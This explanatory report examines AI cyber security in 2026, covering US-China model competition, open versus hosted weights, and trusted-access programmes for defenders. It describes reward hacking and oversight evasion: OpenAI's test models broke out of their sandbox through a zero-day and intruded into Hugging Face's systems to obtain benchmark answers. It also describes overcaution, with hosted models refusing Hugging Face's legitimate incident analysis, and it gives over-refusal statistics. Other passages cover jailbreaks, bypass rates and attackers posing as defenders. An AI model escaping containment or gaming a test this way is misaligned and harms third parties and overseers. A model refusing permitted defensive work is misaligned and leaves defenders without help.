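# Is AI security inherently global? US-China competition and access to AI for cyber defence

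## What does it mean to say that AI security is global?

AI security means protecting computer systems against attacks that use artificial intelligence, and protecting AI systems themselves against attack and theft. It became urgent for governments in 2026, as frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, became good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In June of that year, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The heads of the five agencies expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months.

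Officials often call AI security a global problem. "Global" can mean several things, and the differences matter because the United States and China, which make nearly all of the strongest models, are rivals. To tell the meanings apart, readers need some background on how attacks work and who controls the models.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to break into a computer system or disrupt it. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards agency, lists more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability*, and several include careless procedures and badly set controls as well as faulty code. An exploit is the code or method that makes use of the weakness. Suppose a program accepts a visitor's name without checking its length. An attacker may be able to send an enormous "name" that spills over into the computer's memory and runs commands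 there. The missing length check is the vulnerability, and the oversized name is the exploit. A patch is the new version that the program's maker sends out with the check added.

Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the program's maker does not yet know about it. Once the flaw is public and a patch exists, they call it an N-day, and it stays dangerous as long as some machines lack the patch. Those machines are in the "patch gap". The patch itself helps attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker compares the old version of the program with the new one, sees what changed, and works back to the flaw. Few specialists could do this, and it was slow, so defenders had some weeks to install updates. The researchers, who work at the American AI company Anthropic, found that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do much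 of this work unaided. Given 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, the model built working exploits from eight.

Most attacks exploit flaws that already have a patch, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out. Victims sometimes have good reasons for not having installed it yet. A hospital or bank may need to test an update first in case it crashes its systems, and many updates require shutting systems down temporarily.

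Some attackers will get in anyway. In its guidance *Frontier AI* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) advises organisations to assume they will be breached and to have a plan for it. Incident response means detecting, stopping and investigating an intrusion. Investigators read records of network activity, recover the attacker's code, and try to establish how the attacker got in and what they took.

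### One skill, two uses

The maintainers of an email server and a criminal trying to break into it could both ask a model to read the server's code and list every place where an outsider could run commands. Their requests could be identical, and so could the answers. The maintainers would use the list to write patches, while the criminal would use it to choose a way in.

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he called these capabilities "inherently dual-use". He explained that defenders can use AI systems to attack their own networks before anyone else does, rank the flaws, and draft and test patches. During an incident, the systems can sort through more alerts than a human team could read.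 The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA), describes the same overlap, noting that a model that shortens the search for a flaw from months to hours may speed up both repairs and break-ins.

Attackers and defenders don't necessarily gain equally. A defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it and get the fix onto every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without it. Defenders in critical sectors also need tools they can rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February, notes that AI tools lack standard quality checks, which slows their adoption in these sectors but doesn't slow attackers. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says AI can transform defence but notes that the strongest results so far come from controlled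 trials. It expects a period of severe exposure in the near term, before defenders catch up.

This overlap is a problem for companies that want to keep criminals from using their models. They rely on safeguards, meaning any measure that stops a model from helping with harmful requests. Training can teach a model to refuse, and a classifier, a smaller AI system, can check requests and answers and block those it rates as dangerous. But a safeguard that relies only on the text of a request often cannot distinguish attackers from defenders, so a strict one blocks defenders too. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others, had this problem in July 2026, when American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code from an intrusion and the company's staff turned to a Chinese model.

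Attackers can also target the models themselves, by hiding instructions in a document that a model will read or by corrupting the data it relies on. A company that builds a model into its defences must therefore defend the model too, and a successful attack could give the attacker access to the systems that the model protects.

### Who can refuse, monitor or cut off

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Whoever holds the weights controls how the model is used.

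With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and customers send their requests over the internet. Because every request passes through the provider, it can refuse or record requests and close customers' accounts. It can also quickly tighten or loosen the safeguards for everyone. Attackers do find ways around these safeguards, but the provider can respond when it notices. Defenders who use a hosted model risk having their requests refused, and NCSC-NZ warns that using AI as a service may also send an organisation's source code and other sensitive material to the vendor.

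The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can retrain the copy until it no longer does. The developer receives no record of what the user asks. It also cannot recall the copy, which Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes as the absence of a "kill switch". Websites that distribute models can take one down, which stops casual users, but anyone who already has the files can keep using them and pass them on. These properties raise concerns about misuse, but they also appeal to incident responders, who can examine stolen data or hostile code on their organisation's own machines without asking anyone's permission.

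A thief who copied the weights of a hosted model could strip its safeguards and run it unobserved, much as anyone could if the developer had published the weights. AI security therefore includes protecting AI systems as well as protecting everything else from them.

Many users of open-weight models rent them from a cloud company because the largest models need expensive hardware. The cloud company then has a host's powers over its own service, though a customer who dislikes its rules can move to another host or set up a private copy. A model can also be hosted first and become open-weight later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro over the internet on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot could have refused any user until it released the weights, after which it could refuse only users of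 its own service.

### Who makes the strongest models

As of December 2026, American companies make the strongest hosted models and Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on 3 December and found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of all publicly available models. Its main competitors are OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, and Raschka estimates that it was about three months behind the leading hosted models.

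Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on tests of cyber skill in October, before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. The other large Chinese developers are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese open-weight models, according to a count by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026).

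The division is not complete, since Chinese companies also sell hosted access and some American companies publish weights. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open-weight model, though behind Kimi. Still, a security team that wants the strongest model available at the end of 2026 has to use an American company's model and accept that company's rules. The strongest model it can download and keep is Chinese.

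### Three claims in one phrase

The weakest claim people make when they say "AI security is global" is that the threat is shared. Attacks cross borders, and countries run the same software, so an exploit that works on a computer in Ohio will work on a similar computer in Osaka or Chengdu. Cyber security agencies act on this assumption when they share what they know. NCSC-NZ's *NCSC and partner agencies publish top 15 common vulnerabilities for 2023* announced a list that the American and British agencies helped write, and every flaw on it already had a patch.

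A stronger claim is that the tools are shared, meaning that defenders need models from more than one country. A state with no strong model of its own obviously depends to some extent on foreign ones. France and the Paris Peace Forum had such states partly in mind when they convened a roundtable on AI in cyberspace. The United Nations listing for the event describes states trying to follow a fast-moving threat while "drawing on the same models for their own defence". For the claim to hold for the United States and China too, even a country with excellent models would have to be unable to defend itself with those alone.

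The last claim is that the remedy is shared, meaning that no country can be secure without cooperation. Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expressed a similar view in November 2023, when she spoke of "a need for concerted international action" while introducing security guidelines for AI. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from new global AI security guidelines* reports that British and American agencies developed the guidelines and 16 other nations endorsed them. Much depends on which countries have to cooperate. The Five Eyes statement of June 2026, which the American NSA also published, closes by praising the partnership among the five agencies. Five allies can work together closely without sharing anything with Beijing, so the need to cooperate with allies does not show that a country must also cooperate with its rivals. No country is free of intrusions, so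 "secure" can only mean that the damage stays at a level the government is willing to accept.

The WannaCry attack shows that a threat can be shared when the tools and the remedy are not. In May 2017 this malicious program spread from country to country through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, locking up files and demanding a ransom. Microsoft had issued a patch 59 days earlier, and an organisation that had installed it had closed the route by which the program spread. The organisation needed no AI model to do this, domestic or foreign, so the shared-tools claim was false of this attack. It also didn't need its government to agree on anything with another government, so the shared-remedy claim was false too. Installing an American company's update should not count as international cooperation here, because if buying software counted, nearly every country would already be cooperating with nearly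 every other, and the claim would no longer help a government decide what to do.

The need for foreign tools and the need for cooperation can also arise separately. A company can download a rival country's open-weight model without either government doing anything. Two countries might each have all the models they need and still depend on each other's police, because the criminals attacking each country rent servers in the other.

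### What "inherently" adds

Calling AI security *inherently* global means that a country would still depend on others even if different players took the lead or companies made different decisions. A country's dependence in December 2026 could be real but not meet this standard, because it could result from temporary circumstances.

Both have changed quickly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of open-weight models. Its entries for 2023 are LLaMA and Llama 2, from the American company Meta, and two models from the French company Mistral. By 2026 the entries are models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. Company policy has also changed. OpenAI released no language model weights between 2019 and August 2025, when it released the weights of two models. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) mentions another large American developer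 that returned to open weights in the six weeks before the report's September edition. Rules on refusals are even easier to change, because a provider can rewrite them without training a new model.

The shared-tools claim therefore faces a fairly demanding test. To pass, it needs a reason why models from a single country must always leave a gap, whichever country that is and however its companies behave. American defenders might have no further use for a Chinese model if an American company published weights as good as the best Chinese ones, or if the American hosts let verified investigators submit hostile code. If so, their present need for one comes from the current market and company rules, and is not inherent. That need may still be serious while it lasts, because an incident responder with an intruder on the network cannot wait for a company to revise its policy.

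The test for the shared-remedy claim is whether a country that leads in both kinds of model, and lets all its own defenders use them, would still need other countries to report attacks, repair common software or restrain attackers on their territory. The test for the shared threat is whether it would persist even if countries tried to separate their software and networks. This second test has little to do with who leads in AI.

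## Why did an American company investigate an attack by American models with a Chinese one?

An attack in July 2026 seemed to strongly support the claim that even a country with excellent models needs foreign ones for its defence. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Whether the case supports the claim depends on why the American models refused and what made GLM-5.2 useful.

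### The intrusion

In early July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in popular programs. In each task, a model receives a known flaw and must produce a working exploit, as Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. According to OpenAI (2026), the company reduced its models' tendency to refuse and ran them without the classifiers that guard its public products, to find out the most they could do. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and a more capable one kept for internal research.

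The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models found a zero-day in software that linked it to the outside and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its production systems to get them. All the evidence OpenAI had seen suggested that the models were only trying to score better on the test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an analysis of how releasing model weights affects security, reports that a fuller OpenAI investigation in August identified the internal research model as the main driver.

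The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face detected it through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (keys and passwords for other systems). The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It repaired the flaws, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

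At that point neither company knew who was responsible. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have used an open-weight model, or a hosted one after bypassing its safeguards. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July because it had found some of Hugging Face's credentials while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

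### What the American models refused

The intruder left a record of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Investigators had to put them in order, decode the hostile code, list every credential the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from failed attempts.

Hugging Face first gave this work to hosted frontier models. It had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models in its disclosure of 16 July, but its longer technical report of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted by Forlini). Some commentators have described the refusals more broadly. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for example, says that Hugging Face was unable to use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Hugging Face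 named only Anthropic models.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it used a compressed version that needs less memory, published by the American chipmaker Nvidia. Hugging Face reports that its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. That comparison is with the usual way of doing such work, so it doesn't measure the time lost to the refusals. *The safety penalty*, by Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, says that switching models delayed the response, but not by how long.

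Running the model privately also meant that the attack details and references to stolen credentials in the log did not leave Hugging Face's own systems.

A model that would examine the evidence was useful, but it could not always establish what the evidence meant. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, writes in an article for the security training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The intruding models had scattered pieces of benchmark code around, and investigators could not tell these from real malicious tools.

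### Why safeguards cannot recognise an investigator

The text of a request often does not show whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. This applies to requests to investigate an attack as well as requests to find flaws. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, the difference often lies in who gives a command, which system they control and what authority they have.

A provider cannot safely rely on users' descriptions of their purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compared two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. Three frontier models refused the request with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other, so an attacker who knows this will leave the introduction out.

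The researchers propose that providers should judge what an answer would contribute. Under their framework, providers would consider how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm could follow and how much expertise the answer would supply. They would weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. These criteria are a better basis for a decision than the user's stated purpose, but they probably wouldn't have settled Hugging Face's case, because a detailed explanation of a working exploit can help an attacker a great deal and a victim just as much.

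*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. It used 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US college competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests or answered them too vaguely to be useful. This rate was 18.9% for incident response, 34.3% for the analysis of malicious code and zero for log analysis. Hugging Face's task was nominally log analysis, but its log was full of the kind of material that triggered refusals in the other categories.

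Telling the models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, against 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed the statement from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models had come to associate claims of authority with attempts to deceive them. That association would be reasonable, since attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into treating their tasks as legitimate defensive work, as Soni and Singh reported for Reuters in July.

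The 2024 models are old, so the exact rates will have changed. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark from November, tested ten recent models on 1,290 steps of cyber security work. Five of the seven hosted models, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every request to write an exploit or to show that a flaw was exploitable. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, refused none. The five strict models did between 37.6% and 72.4% of the acceptable work. If one model can refuse every exploit request and still do nearly twice as much acceptable work as another, some of the refusals that defenders meet are avoidable.

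### Anthropic's safety margin

Some refusals of harmless requests are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published nine days before the intrusion began, describes the safeguards on Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to only a few trusted organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. To offer Fable 5 to everyone, Anthropic trained it to refuse some requests, added classifiers, and searched for patterns of misuse afterwards.

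In its account, Anthropic sorts cyber requests by how dangerous they look. Some are plainly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find vulnerabilities in a program, which could easily be for defence. The classifiers for Fable 5 block both kinds. They also block some requests that have only a small chance of being harmful, and Anthropic calls these additional blocked requests the "safety margin".

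The margin protects against two kinds of failure. A classifier sometimes underestimates how dangerous a request is, and with a margin it may still block a harmful request that looks fairly safe. Users also find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past the safeguards. A weak jailbreak may get a user only into the margin, where the answers are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew this would frustrate users with harmless requests, but it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

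Hugging Face's requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, so they must have looked at least ambiguous. They probably fell outside the margin, among the requests that Anthropic means to block. If so, a narrower margin would have helped programmers with ordinary questions but not these investigators, who needed Anthropic to know who they were.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is sensible for a programmer with a routine question, who still gets an answer, if a somewhat worse one. It is less useful to an investigator if the older model refuses too, and both Fable and Opus refused requests from Hugging Face.

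Platformer says the Trump administration imposed the limits on American models as a condition of release. Anthropic widened Fable's classifier after the US government placed an export control on the model in June, and the new version flags more harmless requests during routine coding. But there is no evidence that this change caused the refusals Hugging Face received. The classifier's margin was already large at launch, before the export control, which did not cover Opus.

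### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

A classifier can be very accurate and still block far more defenders than attackers, because attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests about cyber security, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the rest.

| Illustration | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
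|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 50,940 | 949,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,940 blocked requests, 49,950 are benign, or about 98%. In general, if *m* is the malicious share of all requests, *d* the share of malicious requests that the classifier blocks and *f* the share of benign requests that it blocks by mistake, then:

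benign share of blocked requests = *f*(1 − *m*) / [*f*(1 − *m*) + *dm*]

Catching more malicious requests would hardly change the result, since the classifier already catches nearly all of them. Blocking fewer benign requests would help more. But if the provider cut the share of benign requests it blocks from 5% to 1%, about 91% of blocked requests would still be benign. That share would have to fall to roughly 0.1% before blocked requests were half benign and half malicious.

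The classifier may still be a good idea. In the illustration it blocks about 50 harmless requests for every malicious one, which may be a good trade-off if the malicious request could shut down a hospital and blocking the harmless ones delays a few programmers by some minutes each. The trade-off is worse if the attacker can take the same request to an open-weight model that will answer it, or if the person blocked is dealing with an intruder.

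The errors would also be spread unevenly across users. In the illustration, 95% of benign requests go through, and most people who ask about passwords or software updates would never notice the classifier. Incident responders work with hostile code all day, so the classifier would wrongly block a much higher share of their requests. Even at a 5% error rate, an investigator who split a log into 100 batches would have less than a 1% chance of getting all of them through, assuming each batch's chance of being blocked was independent.

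### Sherman's argument against sorting models by country

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Justin Sherman (2026) argues that the United States can weaken its own defence by judging models by where they come from. He accepts that there are reasons to consider banning Chinese models, since they could contain hidden flaws for someone to exploit later, and cheap ones undercut American models. But if Washington had already banned them, he says, Hugging Face would have had only the American models it had already tried. The ban would have stopped an American company from defending its own network, and would have shown attackers everywhere that American companies were not using the best tools available.

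He does not conclude that Chinese models are safe. He wants policymakers to look at particular uses and collect evidence on which models help defenders in practice, using tests designed by experienced security staff. He also wants them to question the assumption that American models are useful for defence just because they are powerful.

Sherman's hypothetical ban understates the options Hugging Face would have had. The company could have looked for an American open-weight model or asked an American provider for special access. Losing the model it chose would have hurt the company in July 2026, but how much depends on how good the substitutes were. His advice to test whether American models help defenders is better supported. Campbell and colleagues and *CyberDualEval* both found that models refuse a good deal of acceptable security work, and neither finding depends on what happened at Hugging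 Face.

Others used the case to argue for looser safeguards. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said the United States should not limit its models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that restrictions on American models will drive customers to Chinese companies. This commercial worry is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI and Anthropic should remove the limits for everybody. Hugging Face was a known victim of an attack and needed a model that would examine hostile code. A provider could allow that for known victims and still refuse anonymous users.

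### Delangue's argument for models that defenders can run

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was more concerned with who controls the model. In an interview for Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, he said a company in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, or a provider that flags its account for trying. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. He added that attackers already use AI agents without restrictions, and that open models are the quickest way to give all defenders the same capabilities, including those outside the largest companies.

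The point about permission is sound, since nobody can withdraw or alter a copy of a model that a security team has already downloaded. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that consulted more than 50 security leaders about the incident, recommends keeping an approved open-weight model in reserve, much as companies keep an incident response firm on retainer. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, Mari DeGrazia recommends using local models alongside commercial ones because each suits different jobs. She too has a stake in the subject, since she teaches a course on local models for investigators.

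The case gives less support to Delangue's claim that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was more capable than any OpenAI had released, and Hugging Face stopped the attack without a comparable model. The attacking models were unrestricted because OpenAI had removed the restrictions for a test, not because their weights were open. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes the related point that the accounts of the incident do not show that ordinary hosted access caused the intrusion or that publishing weights would have prevented it.

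Open models help attackers too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They acknowledge that the same capabilities can benefit defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous.

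Hugging Face has the opposite interest. It earns its money from open models, and Delangue, its chief executive, had previously opposed American policies that would restrict them. Four days after the disclosure, the company published Boudier (2026), *Be Ready Before the Attack*, on its website as a guide to running an open model for cyber defence. None of this makes the advice wrong, but what the company reported is different from what its chief executive wants. Delangue called on X for more powerful models "without restrictions" for all defenders, according to Soni and Singh. The company was more cautious in its disclosure. It advised defenders to have their own model ready and said of the refusals, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

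The advice is also harder for most organisations to follow than it was for Hugging Face, which has the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice. Cisco Talos warns that buying suitable chips can take months and that few security teams know how to run a model on them. It suggests that some organisations could rent dedicated machines from a cloud company, or companies in the same industry could pay for a shared model. Each option takes planning, so an organisation that waits for an intrusion before choosing a model may not have one to use.

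One incident cannot show how often refusals obstruct investigators across the economy, or how much damage they cause. Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion rather than running an experiment, so the case also provides little evidence of how other open-weight models would have handled the same log. That is a reason for caution about the popular reading of the story, in which a Chinese model succeeded where American ones had failed.

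### Open weights or Chinese origin?

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published the weights and the model answered its requests. If Z.ai had offered the same model only over the internet, Hugging Face would have had to send stolen credentials and details of its own network to a company in Beijing, which could have refused the requests as Anthropic did. It is hard to believe the team would have chosen that, so most of the model's appeal came from its published weights rather than its Chinese origin.

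Open weights are not quite enough, because the model may still refuse security work and few teams would want to start retraining one during an attack. The model must also be good enough at the work. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that two independent tests in June had found GLM-5.2 competitive on some tasks in finding flaws and investigating incidents, so Hugging Face had some reason to expect useful results.

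Z.ai had released the model under a licence that lets anyone use it, so Hugging Face didn't need the company's help. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who see the case as proof of the value of China's vision of open, shared AI development. The case is better evidence for openness than for anything particular to China, because an equally capable and equally willing open model from an American company would have served Hugging Face just as well.

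The model's Chinese origin mattered only indirectly, because Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. American defenders do depend on that lead, but this case gives no reason to think the dependence is inherent.

### Could an American model have done the work?

American open-weight models were available in July 2026. Google had released Gemma 4, which *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (May 2026) used as its main model family. The official documentation describes the models as suited to coding, long documents and work as agents, all of which Hugging Face's investigation needed. American open-weight models are also not necessarily strict about refusing requests. In tests by Campbell and colleagues, Meta's Llama refused 6.6% of the students' requests, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

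It is unknown whether Gemma or another American model could have handled 17,600 recorded actions. A weaker model might have decoded the simpler code and made more mistakes in the rest, so people would have had to check more of its work. Even this could have saved time, since the alternative was to do everything by hand. An American substitute was therefore plausible, though Hugging Face had good reason to choose a stronger model if it could get one.

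Hugging Face could also have sought special access to a hosted American model. Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes that loosen the limits for approved security professionals, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, a press report from June. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, only after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme beforehand, the provider would have known who was asking, which was the information the safeguards lacked. Hugging Face might then have been able to do much of the analysis with an American model, although approved users may still face some limits.

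Applying during the attack would have been a poor substitute for joining in advance. As Lee writes for SANS, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is."

Even if Hugging Face had already belonged to a programme such as OpenAI's, it would still have had to send the log, with its references to stolen credentials, to an outside company before it knew who had attacked it. If it had used OpenAI's programme, the evidence would have gone to the company whose models had carried out the attack.

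## Who is given the strongest models for defence, and which countries are left out?

In a trusted access programme, an AI company checks who a defender is and gives them a model with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face had no such arrangement when it began its investigation. These programmes grew quickly in 2026. In April, about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's strongest model for security work. By December, a self-employed researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply. Chinese-owned companies still could not apply, wherever they operated. The US government helped decide who got the least restricted access.

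### From fifty members to an application form

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because it thought its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Instead, it offered the model to organisations that maintain software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States. Nine are technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security companies Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

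The programme became international on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The new partners include suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not name the partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200 organisations.

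Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of the countries, which the Financial Times got from an unnamed source: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, but the list is incomplete. For example, it omits the United Kingdom, although Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the same month that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly.

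OpenAI offered access more broadly. In April it began expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A company statement in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) criticises restricting advanced capabilities to "a very small group of approved partners", as Glasswing did at the time. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

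Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened the safeguards only on less powerful models. Glasswing members are moving to the highest of the program's three levels. Anthropic gave no new membership figure when it announced the change. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had two levels since August, as The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reports.

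### How the companies vet applicants

The levels differ mainly in how much attacking they allow. Companies often hire specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, or keep a "red team" of employees for this. These testers need a model that will write exploits, while incident responders mostly need one that will examine them.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Notable limit |
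|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious code, checking flaws | An individual's access covers only that person |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users, and the US government takes part in the review |
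| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious code, checking patches | Several of the newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to submit a government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its address and business registration number. Both must describe their security work. Applicants must protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires another proof of identity besides a password. Otherwise, a thief who took over an approved account would get the looser safeguards too.

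For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does this work, such as professional certificates, an accreditation or a test report with the client's details removed. The applicant must confirm that it runs background checks on its staff. A small testing firm without a well-known accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. For Specialized Access, the applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what the level below would prevent it from doing.

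OpenAI has similar requirements for individuals but also insists on a physical security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps to sign in. An applicant who fails the identity check may get another attempt, but support staff cannot overrule or explain the decision.

These checks cannot show that an employee of an honest company is also honest, or that a particular request concerns a system the company owns. Both providers therefore keep some safeguards in place after approval.

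### What approval changes

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a known flaw in React, software that many websites use, to illustrate the levels of access that existed in May. A user asked for a working exploit to check whether a patch had fixed the flaw. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused and offered other help, such as a tool to find affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model, built a tool for attacking live targets and used it successfully on a test server. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less, rather than to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

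At every level of access, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that make a service unavailable. It also warns approved users that the safeguards will sometimes block permitted work by mistake.

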